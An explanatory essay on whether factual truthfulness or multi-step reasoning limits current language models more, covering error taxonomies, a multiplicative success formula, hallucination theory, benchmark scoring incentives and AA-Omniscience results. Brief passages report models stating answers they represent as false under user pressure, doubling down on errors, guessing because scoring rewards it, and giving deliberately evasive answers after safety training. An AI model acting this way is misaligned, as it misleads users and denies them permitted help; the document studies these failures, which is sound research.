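# Truthfulness or reasoning: which limits current large language models more, and how to tell

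## What would count as the bottleneck

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use such models to answer exam questions, summarize documents, write software and get advice, and the models sometimes fail in all of these uses. Some failures are failures of truthfulness, which means saying what is true and not asserting what one does not know. Truthfulness covers the facts a model has learned, its ability to produce them when asked, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and its honesty. Other failures come from reasoning, which means deriving an answer by combining or transforming information over several steps. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline or handle harmful requests, can also lead it to hold back on harmless ones.

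Whether truthfulness or reasoning limits current models more depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "limits" means. The answer matters in practice because the two problems need largely different fixes. A larger training set can supply facts a model lacks, which better arithmetic can't do, but it won't correct arithmetic errors.

### One wrong answer and six causes

Here is a problem from school chemistry: how many grams of oxygen does 49 g of potassium chlorate release when it decomposes completely? Two moles of potassium chlorate yield three moles of oxygen gas, so 49 g, or 0.4 moles, yields 0.6 moles of oxygen, which weighs 19.2 g. (*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar problem to illustrate a question that takes several dependent steps.) Now suppose that a model answers 12.8 g, the result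 of treating the ratio of chlorate to oxygen as one to one.

The model may never have stored the reaction, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it for this question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish encoding, having a fact in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from recall, being able to produce the fact when asked. In their example, a model can answer that the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to answer who played their first gig there.

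Whichever reason kept the model from finding the reaction, abstaining (declining to answer for lack of knowledge) would have been better than answering 12.8 g. A model that gives a number anyway is guessing, and its confident false answer is a hallucination. How well a model chooses between answering and abstaining depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

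The model may also have had every fact right but made an error in inference. For example, it recalls the equation, works out 0.4 moles and multiplies by the mass of a mole of oxygen, but omits the factor of 3/2.

A stranger possibility is that the model represents 19.2 g as the answer but states 12.8 g, perhaps because the user insists on it. This would be a failure of honesty, since an honest model states what it represents as true, even when it is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs, whereas most truthfulness tests compare them with the facts. Testers elicit a belief, then check whether the model contradicts it under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure in that benchmark, including one that fits the chemistry case well, in which the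 model has already given a false answer and doubles down on it.

Finally, potassium chlorate is an oxidizer used in fireworks and some explosives, so safety training may lead a model to refuse the question or to give laboratory safety advice instead of a usable number. Unlike an open refusal, an evasive or deliberately imprecise answer is hard to tell from ignorance.

A grader who compares the reply with 19.2 g records a failure in all six cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that correct answers are ambiguous too, because an accuracy score doesn't show whether they reflect memorized knowledge or actual reasoning. They treat the two as ends of a continuum based on how much the model has to transform the information it recalls. A sharp line is hard to draw in the chemistry problem because one model may remember the ratio of two to three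 as a fact and another may derive it by balancing the equation.

Reading a model's written working helps narrow down the bottleneck. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators with a degree in the relevant science to find the first wrong step in solutions written by 15 models. Among the flawed chemistry solutions, 46.5% first went wrong in a calculation, 28.6% in a logical inference and 13.0% in outside knowledge. In biology, 43.5% of first errors concerned knowledge and only 4.7% calculation. But an annotator who sees a false equation cannot tell whether the model lacked the true one or failed to recall it. The solution might also fail again at a later step even if the first error were corrected.

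### Training, thinking and tools

Most arguments about causes rely on what happens when developers change something about a model, which they build in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text. This gives it most of its parametric knowledge, the facts it can draw on from its weights without search or documents. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Developers fine-tune it on examples to imitate and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. Post-training also includes safety training. Calderon and colleagues link each phase to one of the causes above, with encoding failures requiring more capacity or data in pretraining and recall failures requiring work in post-training.

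Other changes need no new training. Many current models generate intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much. Li and colleagues found that the high setting cost about 5.8 times as much per question as the low one on OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or another model.

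Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, combined several of these changes in one small system. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on attempts in which a single query to a stronger model had turned a failure into a success. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with a deduction for the resources used to reach them. On 1,158 hard problems, the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. The improvement is large, but alone it does not show which deficiency the queries made up for, because the stronger model may have supplied facts or done some of the reasoning.

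### A claim about what would change

The bottleneck on a task is the factor whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would raise success on that task the most. Even a careful count of errors does not establish which factor that is, because it does not show what would happen if one factor improved. Since the bottleneck is defined for a particular task, calling reasoning the bottleneck of a model is a claim about a mixture of tasks, which the speaker has usually not specified.

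Lee and colleagues tested the counterfactual experimentally before they trained their system. They cut off small models' failed attempts partway and had the model continue from the same point after inserting either a nudge to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?", or a relevant hint, written by a stronger model, that did not reveal the answer. As a control, they inserted hints from unrelated problems. At points from which the model had never reached the right answer unaided, the unrelated hints did little, the nudges helped modestly, and the relevant hints helped much more. Lee and colleagues call these points knowledge bottlenecks. If at least one unaided continuation succeeded, they call the point an execution bottleneck, which further reflection can often overcome.

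The design comes close to the definition, but its labels are rough. Lee and colleagues drew eight continuations per condition in their main comparison of reflection. If one continuation in ten would succeed from a given point, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the point will look like a knowledge bottleneck even though the model could have succeeded without a hint. They acknowledge that the labels describe what a model can reach in practice under a limited sampling budget. A hint can also provide more than facts, since well-chosen information often suggests the next step. The larger models in the study generally made better use of the hints, so a small model that fails even when given the facts may be failing at something other than knowledge.

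### Success as a product

A small formula makes the definition precise enough to argue with. Suppose that a task needs k facts and n steps of inference. The model refuses with probability f, recalls each fact with probability r and gets each step right with probability s. It succeeds only if it does not refuse, recalls every fact and makes no wrong step. If all these events are independent,

success = (1 − f) · rᵏ · sⁿ

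Here r covers both encoding and recall, because a fact the model never stored harms the answer as much as one it stored but cannot produce. The last factor is familiar from work on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives it by assuming that accuracy per step stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, small error rates add up quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 0.99 accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

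The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the negative logarithm of each factor can measure how much it lowers the product. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same quantity, −ln s, as the rate at which success decays with each step. In an invented example, a model with r = 0.95, s = 0.99 and f = 0.02 is given two tasks that each need four facts.

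| | 30 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Cost of refusals, −ln(1 − f) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cost of recall, −k ln r | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Cost of reasoning, −n ln s | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Success if the model never refused | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Success with perfect recall | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Success with perfect steps | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The same model is limited by recall on the short task and by reasoning on the long one, even though it gets a single step right more reliably than it recalls a single fact. With these rates, the bottleneck changes from recall to reasoning between 20 and 21 steps. The potassium chlorate question resembles the short task, with a handful of facts (the products of the reaction, a few atomic masses) and about five steps.

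*RECON* (2026) shows a similar switch in measured data. It is a benchmark in which agents, models that act over many steps, must answer questions from a long record of events. It compared ordinary systems with one that received a perfect map of the relevant entries. On three families of question, the map raised accuracy by 59 to 64 percentage points, so finding the entries had been the main obstacle. On counterfactual questions and questions about time constraints, it raised accuracy by only 13 to 18 points, to 41.2% and 33.3% respectively. The same logic applies to recalling facts from a model's weights, although that is a different task from searching a record.

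The ranking depends on what counts as an equal improvement. It compares the gains from removing each kind of failure completely, and halving each error rate gives the same order in both tasks. Adding one percentage point to r or s reverses the order on the five-step task, where raising s from 0.99 to 1 lifts success to 0.80 and raising r from 0.95 to 0.96 lifts it to 0.79. By that measure, reasoning would be the bottleneck. That comparison is uneven, because the extra point eliminates every wrong step but only a fifth of the recall failures. Complete removal is also a better basis for comparison because the result doesn't depend on how finely a derivation is divided. Cutting the same derivation into twice as many steps changes s and n but not sⁿ.

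An average refusal rate can also mislead. A rate of 0.02 may mean that the model refuses any given question one time in fifty, or that it always refuses one question in fifty. In the second case, refusal is negligible for nearly everyone, but it is the whole problem for a student whose question about potassium chlorate is always refused.

Two of the six causes, dishonesty and guessing, have no term of their own in the formula. Dishonesty could be added as another factor, the chance that the model states what it has worked out. Guessing is harder to add because success counts only right answers. A model that guesses wrongly and a model that admits ignorance both score zero, so the formula doesn't penalize poor calibration. This makes it a bad measure for someone who would act on the wrong figure. Subtracting points for false answers would penalize wrong guesses and could change which factor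 counts as the bottleneck.

### Where the factors run together

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes independence. One can always write the probability of success as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) does this for questions that chain several facts. Assuming independence also means assuming that one factor can change without changing the others, which is often false for language models.

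The clearest case is thinking, which seems the natural way to raise s but also raises r. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovers 40–65% of the facts that models have stored but do not directly know. If thinking halved the invented model's recall failures and left s unchanged, success on the five-step task would rise from 0.76 to 0.84. Someone who knew only that thinking had helped would probably credit better reasoning, even though the whole gain came from better recall.

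Recall errors can also spoil reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, report that a false fact in a model's thinking makes a false final answer more likely. Training also makes the two factors harder to separate. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning, best known for improving mathematics and coding, can teach models to recall stored facts better. So a gain after "reasoning training" does not by itself show that the earlier weakness was in reasoning.

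The steps within sⁿ also depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of numbers and the exact words to look up, and asked only for a running total, so that neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could explain a failure. When they planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy fell, which means that earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models that used thinking did not show this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents can also do worse on long tasks than independence predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which under independence predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of them.

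Recovery has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a variant in which an error first contaminates a run and only later ruins it. Long-run survival in that variant depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs the damage. In a real system, these effects could close or reverse a gap as narrow as 0.30 against 0.21, but they are less likely to do so for a gap of 0.21 against 0.05.

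### What each cause predicts

A tester can distinguish causes that produce similar answers by changing the conditions and seeing how the answers change. The tester can put the needed facts in the prompt, raise the reasoning effort, or remove refusals, for instance by rewording a harmless request or using a version of the model without safety training. The table gives the expected results when there is only one cause. Its predictions about thinking are the least certain, for the reasons just given.

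These changes do not isolate every cause. When a model guesses because it doesn't know a fact, supplying the fact removes both the ignorance and the guess, so a test for guessing has to give the model a real chance to abstain and check whether it does. A test for dishonesty has to repeat the question without the pressure.

| Cause | Supply the facts | Increase thinking | Remove refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
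| Fact not stored | Large gain | Little gain, unless the model can infer the fact from others | No change |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Large gain | Often a gain | No change |
| Guess where the model should have abstained | A right answer replaces the guess | Uncertain: the model may recall the fact, abstain or guess again | No change |
| Faulty inference | Little gain | Gain if the error was a slip, less if the model lacks the method | No change |
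| Statement the model itself represents as false | Little gain while the pressure lasts | Uncertain | No change |
| Refusal or evasive answer | Little or no change | Uncertain | Gain, up to the limit that recall and reasoning set |

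## Theory: why a model guesses when it does not know

Like the success formula, most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is one of two reasons models state falsehoods confidently. The other is pretraining, which the paper argues would produce false statements even if every training document were true. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

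### Errors from flawless text

Kalai and colleagues show that a model that matches the whole distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining, must make certain kinds of errors. They show this by treating the model as a classifier that labels statements true or false. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting true documents it has seen, but it would then fail to match that distribution.

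Take a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in E). Now build a quiz in which half the items are valid texts sampled from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz indirectly: a text passes as valid if the model would generate it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of items it misjudges, and err the probability that it produces an error when it generates text freely. Then

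err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof counts both errors misjudged as valid and valid texts misjudged as errors. Each error misjudged as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The misjudged valid texts belong to the part of the training distribution below the threshold. A model that matches the data puts about as much of its own probability there, and valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest must go to errors.

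The term δ measures how far the model departs from the data. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down together would improve its predictions.

Suppose that texts about a certain person's birthday always give a date, but the model has never seen the right one and therefore assigns each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the quiz. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model names a wrong date 364 times in 365. If it always said "I don't know", it would make no errors, but δ would rise to 1 and the bound would no longer imply a minimum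 error rate.

Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but δ compares the model with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A model that abstains on unknown birthdays is poorly calibrated in their sense, even if its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. For this reason they hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

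### Facts that appear once

The bound is more concrete for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data could predict. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked errors on such facts to the share of them that appears only once in training. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

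The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and the share of the sample made up of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. The errors in the theorem are mainly on facts the model never saw, and this share estimates how common those facts are.

The full statement subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with δ = 0, the 20% floor becomes about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Country capitals appear so often that the floor is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

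Made-up references don't fit this account well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, that a publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. If so, more data would not be the obvious remedy, because the fact was already in the training data and the model failed to encode or recall it.

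### One bound for facts and reasoning

The theorem does not depend on why the model misjudges a text, so it covers reasoning errors too. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. The model receives the word in fragments (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and conclude that V3 was a poor model for the task.

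That miscount and an unknown birthday both add to the bound's err_iiv term. So do computationally hard problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, where neither stored facts nor any feasible amount of thinking would help. Because the bound depends on the sum of these errors, it cannot show which kind is largest. It would be the same whether nine in ten errors came from missing facts or from faulty inference.

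The arbitrary-facts theorem concerns truthfulness alone, but it gives a minimum error rate for only one class of questions and does not estimate how often users ask them. The theory also does not describe how errors build up over long chains of reasoning, because it counts a response as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten.

### Why a guess pays

Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain when it has not learned the answer in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are evaluated discourages this. Suppose a model has probability c of being right, and a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing scores c on average and abstaining scores 0, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

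A penalty changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns c − (1 − c)L on average, which is above zero only when c > L/(1 + L). To make t the confidence at which answering starts to pay, set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds; the 2026 version has the correct 3.)

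Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and software repair, so a model has as much incentive to guess when it cannot work out a proof as when it does not know a date. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its grading scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. Some factual benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, do subtract points for errors.

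The step from scoring to behaviour is the least secure part of the argument. The derivation shows which policy earns the most points, but a benchmark does not train a model. Kalai and colleagues rely on the plausible claim that developers choose data, methods and models by their headline scores, and they don't test it by training the same model under different scoring rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises their analysis for naming both an inability to retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining without separating the two empirically. That paper compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response differs.

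### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the argument by comparing o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same questions, first without mentioning the scoring, then telling the models that only right answers earn credit and that they should therefore make their best guess.

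| SimpleQA, % of questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI 2025 | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI 2025 | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting 0.05 of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

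The rerun is more informative because it changes the instruction and keeps the model the same. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstention rate by 61.7 percentage points but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible. When both models guessed, their accuracy was nearly equal, which suggests that they could produce a similar number of the facts and differed mainly in whether they abstained on the rest. If only right answers count, GPT-5-mini is limited on these questions by knowledge or recall, and better abstention would not improve its score. But o4-mini's guessing matters far more than the few points of accuracy between the models when errors are penalized.

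These figures come from two models that newer ones have since replaced, and the two differ in many ways besides how readily they abstain. The figures illustrate how scoring can hide guessing, but they cannot show that scoring caused it.

In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring would be enough. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated with each question whether abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no scoring stated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. With the credit for abstaining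 stated as 50%, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, converted to the scale with a penalty of 1.

All four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale at 75% and 90% credit, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Since the models had a clear incentive not to guess, this points to poor calibration as well as bad incentives.

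### Objections from cost and from users

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects on economic grounds: users want confident answers to any question, and a model that first works out how sure it is needs more computation. The safeguard just described does need more, since it generates two answers and compares them. But OpenAI argues that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so. Training can also teach a model to abstain in its ordinary answer, without a second attempt.

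Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains well when a benchmark states the penalty for wrong answers may therefore still have to guess how confident a user wants it to be before it answers.

### Training with penalties

If bad incentives explain much of the guessing, training with better ones should reduce it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) offers early evidence that it does. The paper describes a reward that encourages the language model Qwen3-8B to express uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

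*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off on medical multiple-choice questions. A reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model abstained on 41.0% of questions. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

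*KARL* (2026) explains how training can lead a model to stop answering. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. When the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so training reinforces them. Once every response is an abstention, all scores are equal and learning stops, even if the model could have found the answer with more practice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues, because training may never reach the policy that the scoring rule rates best.

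The outcome also depends on whether the model can improve at the task. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters practised grade-school mathematics, starting at 70% accuracy. A penalty of about 3 for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and still answered 94% of held-out problems. With a penalty of about 9, which requires 90% accuracy, the model reached at most 80% and eventually stopped answering altogether, even though its accuracy on some of the easier problems was probably above 90%. Practice can improve a model's arithmetic but can't teach it a birthday it never saw, so the same penalty may lead to better answers on one task and no answers on another.

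A fixed penalty also teaches only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a stated confidence target, and reports competitive calibration with general abilities largely intact. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that incentives affect guessing, but it comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and does not show how much of the guessing in the largest models is due to incentives.

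### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some theorists make the broader claim that no incentive could remove the problem. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) count hallucination and weak reasoning among five limits that scaling cannot overcome, and conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a similar, earlier proof by Xu and colleagues.

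Their first theorem uses diagonalization, a technique from Cantor's work on infinite sets. They list all the models in some class and all possible inputs. They then define the true answer to the first input to differ from the first model's answer, the true answer to the second input to differ from the second model's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong on at least one input.

The theorem is correct, but it uses an invented set of correct answers, constructed to contradict every model on a list, so it does not show that any model must err about the actual capitals of Europe or the mass of oxygen. The invented answers are also computable, so some program outside the list gets all of them right. Under the theorem's definition, any output that differs from the correct answer is a hallucination, so "I don't know" would be one too.

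Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It assigns input k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof again provides only one input designed to defeat each model. Assigning inputs to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes the proof, because each model then appears infinitely often, but the objections to the first theorem still apply.

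The theorem about undecidable problems concerns whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case, so a model forced to say yes or no will be wrong for infinitely many programs. A model that may abstain can avoid these errors by running the program for an hour, then answering "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" otherwise. It will leave many questions open but never state a falsehood. Turing's result also limits what any amount of reasoning can achieve, and this limit has nothing to do with stored facts.

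*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, describes a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates but has little practical use. In a talk of the same title, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The impossibility theorems rule out a model that answers every possible question correctly, but they don't determine how many questions a model must decline to avoid falsehoods. That number depends on how much the model knows, how well it reasons and how accurately it can tell when its knowledge or reasoning has failed.

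## Comparing scores on factual and reasoning benchmarks

Theory doesn't settle how many of a model's failures come from missing facts and how many from bad reasoning. The best models of late 2026 get close to full marks on two reasoning benchmarks: FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles whose rule the solver must infer from a few examples. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the best result is 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says this score suggests that even the best models are a long way from recalling information reliably. If reasoning is nearly solved and factual recall is not, as these results seem to show, then truthfulness limits current models more.

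That inference wrongly assumes that the two kinds of score are on the same scale. The score of 54 is also a poor measure of how often the model says something false.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs the benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law has many possible answers, so the agent specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many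 laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

Models answer without search or documents and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. For example, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is graded as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model is unsure as not attempted.

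Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator that excludes the questions the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so a rate of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of the model's answers are false.

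In the launch results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 had the same accuracy but different net scores. Each answered 39% of questions correctly, which left 61 of every 100 without a correct answer. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49 of those 61 wrongly, and its net score was about 39 − 49 = −10. Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it gave about 39 wrong answers and its net score was close to zero.

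A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues note that no model did this, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

### From 5 to 54

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model's accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. Its net score and accuracy together imply that it still answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Claude Fable 5 had reached 43 by August 2026, according to Artificial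 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

Artificial Analysis then released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company filtered out saturated questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. On 1 November 2026, the top three models on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard were Gemini 4 Carbon (54), Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).

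Each of the three measures can be calculated from the other two. In the table, ≈ marks values calculated this way from rounded figures.

| Model | Test version | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | ≈ −10 | 39% | ≈ 49% | ≈ 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | v1 | ≈ 0 | 39% | ≈ 39% | ≈ 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 4.8 | 36% | ≈ 31% | ≈ 33% | 48% |
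| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 43 | 65% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 13% | ≈ 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | ≈ 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | ≈ 37% | 11% |

Carbon's score of 54 reflects missing or incomplete answers more than wrong ones. The model gives a wrong answer to about one question in twenty and no full answer to more than a third. Of the answers that the grader marks right or wrong, about 93% are right. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but only about 76% of its answers marked right or wrong are right.

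The hallucination rate can also mislead in comparisons between models with different amounts of knowledge. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 22%, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 63%. There were far fewer questions that Fable 5 didn't answer correctly, but it guessed on a larger share of them.

Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for an older Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so by that measure Tom's Hardware is wrong to call Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. The article seems to have mistaken the highest net score for the lowest hallucination rate. Argon is not in the top three by net score, so its accuracy cannot be much above 49%. It makes few mistakes partly because it leaves so many questions unanswered.

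### Missing facts against bad guesses

A model's net score falls short of 100 by the percentage of questions it did not get right plus the percentage it answered wrongly, so wrong answers count twice. Carbon falls 46 points short, about 41 for questions it did not get right and 5 for the added penalty on wrong answers. Fable 5.1 falls 54 points short, 32 for questions it did not get right and 22 for the penalty.

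This lets us apply the definition of a bottleneck to the test. If Fable 5.1 learned half of the answers it now lacks and kept guessing at the same rate, it would get 84% right and 11% wrong, and its net score would rise by 27 points to 73. If it learned nothing new but halved its hallucination rate, its net score would rise by 11 points to 57. Carbon would gain about 23 points from the first change and about 2 from the second.

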